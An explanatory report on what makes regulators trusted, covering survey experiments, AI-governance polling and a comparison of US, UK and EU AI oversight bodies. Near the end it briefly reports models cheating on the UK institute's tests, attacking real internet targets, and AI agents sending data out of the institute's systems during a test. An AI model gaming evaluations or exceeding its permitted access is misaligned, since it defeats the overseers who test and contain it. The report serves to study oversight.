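Researchers have tested several ways of raising trust in regulators, mostly with survey experiments. Participants read a short story, called a vignette, in which a regulator deals with a problem. The researchers vary one part of the story, such as whether the regulator explains its decision, and ask participants how much they trust the regulator. Because participants are randomly assigned to versions, a clear difference in trust between the groups very probably comes from the part that varied.

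A measure that raises public trust can make that trust less warranted if it works equally well for a bad regulator. In the invented public B, 60% of people trusted a good oversight body and 15% trusted a bad one. Suppose a publicity campaign adds 10 points to both figures. A citizen's trust would then be weaker evidence that a body is good. If half of all bodies are good, the chance that a trusted body is good would fall from 80% to 70/(70 + 25), or about 74%. If the campaign raised trust only in good bodies, the chance would rise to 70/(70 + 15), or about 82%.

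### Publishing decisions

For *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies* (2021), Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues surveyed 1,546 Dutch adults about the country's financial regulator, health care inspectorate or education inspectorate. A control group read only a general description of the agency. Everyone else also read that the agency had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance, and later imposed a sanction. Some of them were also told the agency's reasons, how it had reached the decision, or both.

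People who read about the decisions trusted the agency more, but the effect was fairly small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in trust. The results imply that a random person who had read about the decisions would trust the agency more than a random person from the control group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect was clear for the education and health inspectorates, but for the financial regulator it was too small to distinguish from chance. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that financial regulation may feel more abstract and further from daily life.

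It is hard to say how much of this was due to openness. The control group didn't read about any punishment, so the other groups may have trusted the agency more for being tough. Giving reasons added nothing overall, though it helped the education inspectorate, which had fined a school. More people disagreed with that sanction, so readers may have read the explanation more closely. The three agencies paid for the data collection and each employed one of the researchers, but the disappointing result for the financial regulator is some reassurance that this didn't distort the findings.

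A bad regulator could easily do what the agencies in these stories did. It could publish one sensible decision and say nothing about ten cases it had ignored, and readers would see the same text. A duty to publish *every* decision is much harder to abuse, but its benefits depend on outsiders checking the decisions for suspicious patterns, so an experiment with a single story can't measure those benefits.

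The Dutch participants' answers before the experiment also suggest that trust depends little on knowledge. About 63% said they trusted the financial regulator to do its job well, but only 28% said they had a reasonably good idea of what it did. At least 35% therefore trusted it without knowing much about its work.

Other experiments on openness have had mixed results. In studies that Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues review, openness made people see decisions as less legitimate, especially on contested topics. In one experiment about new school rules, explaining the reasons made people more willing to accept the rules, but describing the deliberations did not. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, 2020) reports two experiments on whether simply knowing that openness laws exist makes people trust agencies more. The results went against the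 researchers' expectations, and they concluded that the popular belief that transparency builds trust needs more critical examination.

An honest account of how a regulator works may include compromises that people dislike. If they trust the regulator less because they have learned something true, their trust may be closer to what it deserves, so these disappointing results don't show that openness is a mistake.

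Regulators also publish information about the companies they oversee. *Regulators as guardians of trust* (2024) describes an experiment in which 5,303 people in the Netherlands read one of 12 kinds of disclosure about consumer rights, health care safety or nuclear safety. On average, disclosure slightly raised trust in the regulated industries, though the effect depended on the field and the type of disclosure. The experiment did not measure trust in the regulator itself.

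Such disclosures are only as reliable as the inspections behind them. If the regulator in Gujarat had published the false readings that auditors reported under the old rules, it might have reassured people living near the factories even though they had good reason to worry.

### Fines and strictness

A later experiment separated toughness from openness. For *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, 5,765 people in six countries read about a vegetable grower that used too much of a toxic pesticide, a bank that failed to stop money laundering, and a hospital that kept patients' data on an insecure server. Only some participants also read how the regulator responded.

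Learning about the regulator's response raised trust by only 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. The type of response mattered a little more. Participants who read that the regulator had imposed a high fine trusted it 0.14 points more than those who read that it had issued a warning. A strict interpretation of the rules added 0.13 points compared with a flexible one. Dutch participants' trust was 0.88 points higher than Israelis', about six times the effect of a fine.

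Toughness had the strongest effects in Israel, where trust was lowest. The researchers suggest that trust in the other countries may already have been near the highest level most regulators can expect. They also think people may want punishments to fit the case, with fines for deliberate or repeated violations and leniency for a first careless mistake. Participants had too little information about the companies in the stories to make that judgement.

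A captured regulator could gain the same extra trust by fining a company with little influence, and nothing in the experiment suggests that participants would have noticed. Judging regulators by their fines could also discourage them from giving warnings when warnings would work better.

### After a failure

Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025), in *Damage control*, examined what a regulator should say when the news reports that it has failed. They showed 1,568 Danes stories in which broccoli with too much pesticide poisoned people, hackers stole data from an unsecured hospital server, or a bank's faulty computer system overcharged customers. Each participant read two stories. In some versions nobody asked the regulator to comment, and in others it refused to comment or gave one of four replies:

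- **Justification.** There was a problem, but the agency had operated within acceptable standards.
- **Excuse.** There was a problem, but the agency had too few resources.
- **Apology.** The agency accepted responsibility and apologised unconditionally.
- **Plan.** The agency accepted responsibility and had assigned more staff to prevent a repeat.

The table shows average trust on a seven-point scale when the regulator had been too lax.

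| | Nobody asked | Refused to comment | Justification or excuse | Apology or plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety | 3.92 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Data protection | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Finance | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.64 | 3.58 |

Accepting responsibility produced more trust than refusing to comment in all three fields, but not significantly more than admitting a problem without accepting responsibility. When Aleksovska and colleagues compared the replies one by one, the justification and the plan were the most successful. The justification produced more trust than refusing to comment in food safety and finance, and the plan did so in data protection and finance. In another version of the finance story, where the regulator had been too strict rather than too lax, no reply made a significant difference.

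This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the public will reward candour. A regulator that cares only about its reputation could say it had kept to acceptable standards, without accepting blame or changing anything. The US aviation regulator defended its certification of the Boeing 737 MAX in a similar way. Such a justification is sometimes true and deserves belief, but the participants had no way to check. They could not judge the plan either, because they read that the agency had assigned more staff but could not see whether the new staff did any good.

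However, accepting responsibility did not reduce trust in any field compared with when nobody had asked for a comment, and in data protection it increased trust significantly. An agency that is honest for other reasons may therefore lose little by accepting responsibility once the failure is public.

A regulator faces a harder decision about whether to reveal a failure that nobody has discovered. Aleksovska and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which a regulator lost less trust if it announced its own failure before the newspapers reported it, but a regulator may hope that nobody will ever find out. If, for example, confessing would lower trust by 0.3 points and being caught would lower it by 0.5, a regulator that cares only about trust will hide the failure whenever the chance of being caught is below 60%. Whistleblowers, courts and reporters can raise that chance, so they may do more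 than the public's goodwill to make regulators candid.

Over a longer period, trust may depend more on what other people find out and change. Bernardo Rangoni studied how trust in European financial regulation gradually recovered after the financial and eurozone crises. According to a summary by the GOVTRUST Centre of Excellence (2026), a research centre at the University of Antwerp, Rangoni concludes that public investigations, real reforms and greater openness can together be enough to repair trust. A public investigation is harder for a failed regulator to control than its own apology. However, the study covers only one case and doesn't show how much each measure contributed.

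### Admitting drawbacks

Public authorities often worry that people will refuse something useful if they hear about its disadvantages. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested this in 2021 with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, who read different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Some descriptions were open about its good or bad features, while others were vague and reassuring.

Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust. An authority that wanted as many vaccinations as possible in the next week might therefore keep quiet about the drawbacks, but people might then trust it less in the next epidemic.

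Admitting a product's drawbacks can be evidence of a regulator's honesty, because a body that mainly wanted to promote the product would be less willing to reduce public acceptance of it. Such a body could still admit a small drawback to win trust while hiding a large one, for example by discussing sore arms from a vaccine at length and leaving out a rare but serious side effect. The admission is better evidence when outside experts can confirm that it leaves out nothing important.

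### Performance and staff

Kappler, Verhoest and colleagues, in *What drives trust in regulatory agencies* (2024), directly tested the effect of performance on trust. They surveyed 752 politicians, officials, company managers and other insiders in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. Participants read about a fictional energy regulator that an independent committee had criticised for struggling to recruit qualified staff, breaking purchasing rules and making poor decisions. The committee looked again a few years later and, depending on the version, found that the regulator had or had not improved.

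Participants who read about an improvement rated their trust at 6.32 on an eleven-point scale, compared with 5.18 for those who read that nothing had changed. Whether the regulator belonged to the European Union or a national government made no significant difference. Kappler and colleagues think insiders care less than ordinary citizens about an agency's level of government because insiders know more about how agencies work.

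The result is encouraging because participants trusted the regulator more when it was better. But they learned whether it had improved from the story, which gave them no reason to doubt the committee. Real review teams can be wrong, as the foreign experts were about the independence of Japan's nuclear regulator. The experiment therefore shows that insiders respond to performance when a credible source reports it, but not that they can recognise good performance on their own or that the public would respond in the same way.

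Staff qualifications seem to matter less than one might expect. GOVTRUST summarises a 2026 study by Bastiaan Redert and colleagues, who combined a survey of 1,385 people in six countries with information about regulators' staff. Trust did not differ significantly with the staff's level of education. Respondents overall had less trust in regulators with more staff who had worked in the private sector. Business representatives trusted such regulators more, while people representing public interests trusted them less. Both groups may have concluded that former industry staff understand companies and may sympathise with them.

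Another 2026 study, by Redert, Amber van Heerebeek and colleagues, found that worse regulation may sometimes earn more trust. They surveyed 585 representatives of business and other interests in eight European countries. Trust was higher where regulators were transparent, let these groups take part and met them often. But business groups also tended to trust a regulator more when they thought its rules favored them, including when they thought it was enforcing the rules too weakly.

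A company can reasonably trust a lenient regulator to look after the company's interests. The public needs something different from the regulator, so it should not treat an industry's trust as evidence that the regulator deserves public trust. For instance, an AI developer may praise its evaluator because the evaluator is fair and competent, or because it is easy to please.

Both of Redert's studies are surveys, so they can't establish what causes trust. For example, a regulator that people already trust may find it easier to arrange frequent meetings.

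### Meeting the officials

Most survey participants never meet anyone from the regulator, but *Tangled Webs of Trust* (Hawkins, 2024) studied people who sometimes did. In 2013 and 2014, Hawkins held interviews and focus groups with 27 people living near five English sites for fracking, a method of extracting gas by injecting fluid into rock at high pressure. About a third supported fracking, a third opposed it and a third were ambivalent.

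Residents wanted qualified experts to make the decisions, and many initially expected the Environment Agency to have such experts. Some changed their minds after the agency's officials answered questions badly at public meetings. One resident complained that the officials hadn't read the published studies of health risks, and that villagers knew more about them than the agency did.

Hawkins argues that trust in individual officials, their institution and the wider political system cannot be separated. A clumsy answer from one official can make a whole agency look incompetent. Distrust of the government can also affect how people see an agency's staff before those staff have said anything. Only about 31% of people trusted the government at the time of the interviews, so even an excellent agency would have started at a disadvantage. The sample was small and local, and Hawkins doesn't claim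 it represents the country.

A public meeting can be a better test of a regulator than a leaflet, because residents can ask questions that the regulator didn't choose. It is a poor test if the regulator chooses the questioners, as happened at the symposium about the Ikata nuclear plant. Even when the questions are genuine, the regulator can send a charming press officer who knows little, while a shy engineer who knows a lot may make a bad impression. Residents who have read the research are more likely to notice the difference, and they can explain it to their neighbors.

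### Which measures depend on merit?

The next table gives the main experimental results in standard deviations so that they can be compared. Some are approximate conversions of the published figures. With an effect of 0.1, a random person who read the more favorable version would trust the regulator more than a random person who read the other version about 53% of the time. With an effect of 0.6, this would happen about 66% of the time.

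| What the regulator did | Effect on trust | Could a bad regulator do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published decisions that included a sanction | 0.35 | Easily, if it chooses which decisions to publish |
| Imposed a fine instead of a warning | 0.10 | Yes, against a company with little influence |
| Accepted responsibility instead of refusing to comment | 0.35–0.38 | Easily, once the failure is public |
| Improved, according to an independent committee | 0.6 | Only if it deceived or influenced the committee |

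The measure that is hardest to fake has the largest effect, which is encouraging. The comparison is rough, though, because the committee experiment used insiders and the other experiments used ordinary citizens.

Publicizing selected decisions, apologizing, offering justifications and using good speakers mostly improve a regulator's appearance, so they don't help people tell a good regulator from a bad one. They are still worth using, since a good regulator that communicates badly may lose trust it deserves. Whether independent evaluation or a duty to publish everything raises trust depends much more on the regulator's merit. Admitting serious drawbacks and answering unplanned questions fall in between, because a bad regulator can do both but takes a bigger risk than a good one.

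None of these experiments tested whether people could tell a good regulator from a bad one when both were trying to look good. Researchers could test this by collecting public statements that real regulators made before an inquiry judged their work, and removing the names. Participants would read the statements and say how much they trusted each regulator. Some would also read an outside evaluation from the same period. A useful evaluation would widen the gap in trust between the regulators later judged good and those judged bad.

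### First reactions

All the vignettes measure what people think a few minutes after reading a story. Participants usually hear no opposing views from newspapers, campaigners or friends, and the researchers don't ask them again a month later. An apology that raises trust on the day may look worse if the same failure happens again. Small effects could also add up, so a regulator that makes sound decisions for ten years may gain far more trust than one story produces.

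The experiments also make sure participants read the story, which a regulator cannot do with the public. If publishing a decision raises trust by 0.35 standard deviations among people who read about it, but only one person in twenty does, average trust rises by less than 0.02.

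## How far does the public trust those who oversee AI?

Most people in the United States and Britain want more regulation of AI, but few trust AI companies or their own government to manage the technology well. Pollsters have mostly asked about governments, companies and hypothetical agencies, and very rarely about the bodies that already test AI systems.

### American polls

For Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), pollsters asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Nearly half (48%) chose independent experts outside the government and the AI industry, and a third (33%) chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, were each chosen by 21%, and 17% trusted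 nobody on the list.

These figures rank the options but don't measure how much people trust each one. Respondents could pick only three, so someone who trusts five has to leave two out, and someone who barely trusts any may pick the three least bad. "Independent experts" also had an advantage because the description includes independence, one of the main features that make an overseer trustworthy. A real auditor would have to convince people that it was independent.

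In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, only 3% of American adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This is stronger evidence of support than if the question had mentioned no drawback, although respondents were not told how long the delay might be.

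Many adults also don't trust either political party to handle AI. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said they could trust neither.

People still want the government to act. According to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. That is more than twice the share who picked a new federal agency in Navigator's poll the same month. The two results are compatible because the Harris question was about what should happen, while Navigator limited respondents to three choices from a list that also included experts, companies and international organisations.

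### Have Americans become less trusting?

The best early baseline is a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults, reported in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020). Each respondent saw five organisations, randomly chosen from a list of 15, and rated their confidence in each to manage AI in the public's best interests. Some 41% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies", but only 26% had as much in the federal government.

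Two later surveys also asked about both. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from 1,099 Americans in mid-2023. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports a University of Southern California survey that asked 2,980 Americans in October 2026 whether they trusted each to do what was best for society in developing data centers.

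| Date | What the figures measure | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | At least a fair amount of confidence in them to manage AI | 41% | 26% |
| May–July 2023 | Average trust, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much) | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| October 2026 | No trust *at all* on data centers | 71% | 59% |

The public trusted companies much more than the government in 2018, slightly more in 2023 and less in 2026. The survey questions differ too much to say how far trust in companies fell, and people may be angrier about a data center near their home than about AI in general. But Quinnipiac found that only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, which also suggests a fall since 2018.

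Zhang and Dafoe also found that respondents trusted each of the large technology companies named in the survey less than they trusted "tech companies" as a category. This matters for polls about imagined bodies, because independent experts might also lose support if a pollster named an actual laboratory and mentioned who funds it.

### British polls

Surveys in Britain show growing demand for an independent AI regulator. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2023) asked more than 4,000 adults who should be responsible for making sure AI is used safely, and the most common answer was an independent regulator, at 41%. That share was 58% in the next wave, in 2024–25, according to NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence*. Over the same period, the share who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%, according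 to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), which describes a survey of 3,513 UK residents.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, ran another poll in late 2025. TechRound reports that 89% of respondents supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and 84% feared the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. So people want an independent regulator partly because they distrust the government, which would have to set it up.

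Diffusion's *UK Compass*, based on a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10% preferred to rely on voluntary guidelines. But only 18% trusted the government's ability to control AI, while 80% distrusted it, including 48% who did not trust it at all.

Diffusion concludes from its focus groups that people think the government is competent to act but too influenced by the AI industry. One civil servant complained that people from AI companies, and from think tanks those companies fund, filled the government's advisory groups. That would be a complaint about capture, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's 84% figure supports it. However, the 80% were answering a question about the government's *ability* to control AI, and some of them may have thought the technology was moving too fast for any government.

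Ethnic minority respondents were more likely than white British respondents to trust the government on AI (31% compared with 16%), even though groups that have faced discrimination can have good reason to doubt official institutions.

### A poll about a real body

ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 74% of UK adults surveyed supported making the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, into a regulator, and 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the institute. YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults on 16 and 17 January 2025 for ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on the most powerful AI.

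Neither question measures trust in the institute. A person might want it to have more power because she thinks it does good work, or she might know nothing about it but distrust AI companies and want somebody to check them. No published survey appears to have asked how far people trust the AI Security Institute to do its job.

Many people who answered a poll about trust in the institute would never have heard of it. Zhang and Dafoe offered short explanations of the less familiar organisations on their list, and about one in five respondents still answered "don't know". Others presumably guessed from the name. A better poll would first ask people what they know about the institute and report the informed answers separately, as the Food Standards Agency's survey does.

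### Europe and other countries

Attitudes to AI have become more favorable in several European countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), drawing on Ipsos polls from 30 countries, reports that the share of people who thought the benefits of AI products outweighed their drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. Attitudes could have improved without any change in trust in regulators, for instance because chatbots became more useful.

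Researchers have found the same combination of attitudes in other surveys. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the evidence, concludes that people generally support regulating AI but often have only low to middling trust in companies or governments to do it well.

### Does trust go with lower perceived risk?

In research on other hazards, the correlation between trust and perceived risk is typically about −0.3, and the figure for AI is similar. Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by asking people how strongly they agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and might harm them personally, other Americans and future generations. Perceived risk had a correlation of −0.31 with trust in government, which accounted for about 10% of its variation, and −0.39 with trust in AI companies.

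The result depends on how one measures trust. The correlation of −0.31 comes from a single question about how much people trusted governments. When Bullock and colleagues averaged this with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, the correlation shrank to −0.12. The drop makes sense because a person can believe a government has the power to regulate AI without trusting it to use that power well.

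It is also unclear whether trust in government makes AI seem less risky. A general liking for AI could produce both attitudes, as may have happened with GM food. The published correlations allow a rough check. People who trusted governments also tended to trust AI products such as chatbots (0.62), and people who trusted the products saw less risk (−0.43). Among people with equal trust in the products, the expected correlation between trust in government and perceived risk is

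(−0.31 + 0.62 × 0.43) / √((1 − 0.62²)(1 − 0.43²)) ≈ −0.06

So nearly all of the link disappears. A general liking for AI could explain this, but so could trust in government leading people to trust AI products, which then seemed less dangerous. The wording may also have inflated the correlations, since the question described governments and companies as "parts" of AI systems, and some people probably rated everything on the list similarly.

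Evidence is mixed on whether people who trust the institutions responsible for AI are more likely to support it. In an exploratory analysis, Zhang and Dafoe found that trust in the organisations developing or managing AI did not predict support for developing it, which went against earlier research on GM food and nanotechnology. By contrast, the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* reports that, in a survey of 3,727 UK adults, enthusiasm for AI was strongly related to trust in public institutions to manage and regulate it.

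### Favoring AI out of distrust

Distrust of institutions might make some people like AI more. Someone who thinks local officials take bribes may prefer to have a computer decide who gets a building permit. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) call this the substitution pathway. The opposite is the stewardship pathway, in which people welcome AI because they trust institutions to govern it responsibly.

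Flanders and Nungsari analysed provisional World Values Survey data on whether 40,960 people in 24 countries thought AI was good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology in general was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer overall and one of the leading predictors in every country. Some kinds of trust also helped predict the answer, but the pattern varied by country.

The survey had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace a particular institution, so its data cannot show that anyone favored AI because they distrusted institutions. Flanders and Nungsari suggest this as a possibility, citing a 2024 study by Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar, which found that distrust of humans can increase trust in AI for moderating online content. Content moderation is a narrow task, and people may feel differently about AI in a court or a hospital.

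If both pathways exist, they could cancel out in a national poll. Suppose that trust in institutions and a favorable view of AI have a correlation of 0.3 in one half of the population and −0.3 in the other, and that the halves are otherwise similar. A pollster who looked only at the whole population would find no correlation, even though trust and views of AI were related in each half.

If some people turn to AI because they have lost trust in government, as in the substitution pathway, then enthusiasm for AI would be a poor sign that people trust those who oversee it. A government that saw AI use rising might wrongly conclude that its regulator had earned the public's confidence.

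### Wanting regulation without trusting the regulator

Politicians could similarly mistake support for regulation as a sign that people trust whoever would carry it out. In the survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed, people who trusted the government less were somewhat more likely to want to slow down AI development (a correlation of −0.28). Perceived risk predicted that wish much better (0.60). People seem to want regulation mostly because they are worried, and worried people tend to be less trusting in general.

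Trust in government still appears to be linked to views on AI regulation after accounting for trust in AI companies. People who trust one usually trust the other, and those who trust AI companies see less need for rules. When Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar backgrounds and equal trust in AI companies and products, those with more trust in government wanted more regulation. An increase of one standard deviation in trust in government, measured with all three questions, was associated with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI down. Without these adjustments, the two had almost no correlation (−0.05).

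A person who distrusts both the government and AI companies may still support a new regulator as the less bad option. That support might not last. If the regulator turned out to be weak, she would have little reason to defend it, and if it banned a product she liked, she might see the ban as more evidence that the government can't be trusted.

Even a perfect measure of trust in a real regulator would not show whether that trust was warranted, as the earlier example of two publics illustrates. None of these polls compares people's trust with how well an overseer performs, so the 18% of British adults who trust the government to control AI could be too few or too many.

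### A survey that could measure warranted trust

Researchers could test whether trust depends on performance by describing an oversight body to people and varying its record. The body should be fictional, because it would be unfair to a real institute to tell thousands of people that it had failed when it hadn't.

Every participant would read about an institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In half of the descriptions, an outside review has found that the institute catches nine in ten dangerous models, and in the other half, four in ten. Researchers would separately vary features unrelated to performance, such as an impressive building, a well-spoken director and a statement of principles. They would then ask participants whether they would rely on the institute's word that a new model was safe.

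Here is one set of results they might get. The numbers are invented.

| Share who would rely on the institute | Plain description | Impressive description |
|---|---|---|
| Catches nine in ten dangerous models | 55% | 65% |
| Catches four in ten | 40% | 50% |

An institute's record of catching dangerous models changes this public's trust by 15 points, while its impressive features change trust by 10. An impressive institute that misses most dangerous models therefore gets almost as much trust as a plain one that catches nearly all of them. A normal poll would show only that half the public trusted the impressive but incompetent institute.

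The survey could also test whether trust is at the right level. Suppose participants learn that 20 in every 100 models are dangerous and that the institute never stops a safe one. If it catches nine in ten dangerous models, it clears 82 of the 100, of which 2 are dangerous, or about 2%. If it catches four in ten, it clears 92, of which 12 are dangerous, or about 13%. Researchers could ask participants how likely a cleared model is to be dangerous and compare their answers with these figures. Someone who answers 2% in both cases trusts the institute too much when it catches only four in ten, while an answer of 50% in both shows too little trust in either case.

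Few people will ever see such a review, so another group should get the same description with only a link to the review. Suppose the record changes trust by 15 points among people who read about it in the description, but by only 2 points among those who have to click. Then people are willing to withdraw their trust from a bad institute but rarely discover that they should. The 2-point change is closer to how much trust a real institute would lose by doing poor work.

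This experiment is feasible because the main part would need about 3,100 participants, roughly as many as the largest polls described here, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of the record. Measuring how the effect differs between groups, such as people who do and don't trust the government, would take many more participants.

Participants would still have no reason to doubt the fictional review, whereas the public often has to choose between a critical report and an agency's denial. Regular polls about real bodies could help. Pollsters could ask the same question every six months about the AI Security Institute and an unrelated regulator, such as the Food Standards Agency. If trust in the institute fell by 8 points after a critical review and trust in the food regulator fell by 3, about 5 points of the institute's fall would probably be due to the review or to something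 else specific to AI. If trust in the institute stayed the same whatever reviewers found, that would suggest that people either weren't hearing about the institute's performance or were basing their trust on something else.

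## Do today's AI oversight bodies deserve trust?

No existing AI oversight body deserves trust for everything the public might want from it. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes findings that embarrass powerful developers, but it can't make them hand over a model. The European Union's AI Office can demand a model and fine its developer, but it has had those powers for only four months. The US government's testing centre has stopped publishing its research. Developers usually choose and pay their private auditors.

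| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | Private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise and access | Small budget; voluntary access | Skilled staff; early access, but only voluntary | Legal right to examine models; little testing record so far | Skilled but few; developers set the terms |
| Independence | No permanent head; informal reporting to the White House | No developer funding, but part of the government | Part of the Commission, which also promotes AI | Developers usually choose and pay them |
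| Power | None over releases | None over releases | Can demand information, restrict or withdraw models, and fine developers | None |
| Publication | Stopped in 2026 | Frequent, including findings against leading developers | No general duty to publish evaluations | Varies; developers may remove material |
| Review and correction | Questions from Congress; lawsuits over records | Questions from Parliament; published an account of its own incident | EU courts; a panel of independent scientists | No common system |

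### The US centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

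The centre tests models for dangerous abilities and helps develop tests for others to use. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than leading American ones. The evaluation was useful, but an American agency risks little by criticising a Chinese company, so it was weak evidence that the centre would be as frank about OpenAI.

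Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of tests meant to help government agencies judge a model's chemistry risks. Scale AI, which published DualChem, sells data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. Somebody without customers in the industry should check the tests, though these ties don't make them bad.

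In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has also been the centre's acting director since then. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

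The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit of one developer costs at least $1 million, so the whole budget would pay for at most ten such audits, with nothing left for research.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but said that President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. Some defenders of the new arrangement quoted in the story think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. They may be right, since a testing centre can't protect anyone if nobody in power listens to it.

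There are also security reasons for secrecy. Hostile governments could, for example, use a public ranking of models by hacking ability to choose which one to steal. An executive order from June 2026 therefore set up a classified system for testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Participating developers give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners.

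The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under this order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. The paper suggests that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the work, because they have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. But they depend on the Defense Department for contracts, so they would be much more independent of the developers than of the government.

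Outsiders have found it hard to learn even how the system works. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had announced its evaluation framework without publishing it. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group that had sued for them.

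Security is a good reason to keep test questions secret, but a much weaker one for hiding how many models the government has tested, how long it spent on each, or whether developers fixed what it found. The informal reporting line is also worrying because it could hide political pressure. If the White House ordered the centre in writing to soften a finding, a congressional committee could ask for the order, but a phone call may leave no record.

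In the earlier example with independent and captured bodies, a citizen who saw no embarrassing findings became more suspicious of the body. Here, the silence is weaker evidence about the centre's staff, who may be as honest and skilled as they were in 2025, because the order to stop publishing reportedly came from above them. But the order shows that politicians can silence the centre, which matters more to someone relying on it to raise an alarm.

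### The UK's AI Security Institute

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the British institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November. Its published findings suggest that this origin has not made it too friendly to the three companies. It has reported that leading models cheated on its tests and that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real targets on the internet.

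In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with bringing top technical staff into government on lower salaries than companies pay, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The claim about vulnerabilities rests on the annual report of the institute's own department, which has an interest in making the institute look successful.

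Inspect, the institute's software for running tests, offers better evidence of quality because several other national institutes and independent evaluators have chosen to use it. Anyone can read its code. But if most evaluators use it, an undetected fault could give them all wrong results.

The institute often gets access to AI models before their release. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the institute's evaluation of Mythos, which showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, made other governments want to learn from the institute.

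The AI Security Institute also responded fairly well when its own test went wrong in July. Its *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what the AI agents were doing. The institute published its account and a full technical report a week later, on 4 August, which is quick for any public body. A more cautious institute might have prevented the incident by not giving the agents open internet access.

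### The letter to the prime minister

The AI Security Institute's two directors sent a warning to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript.

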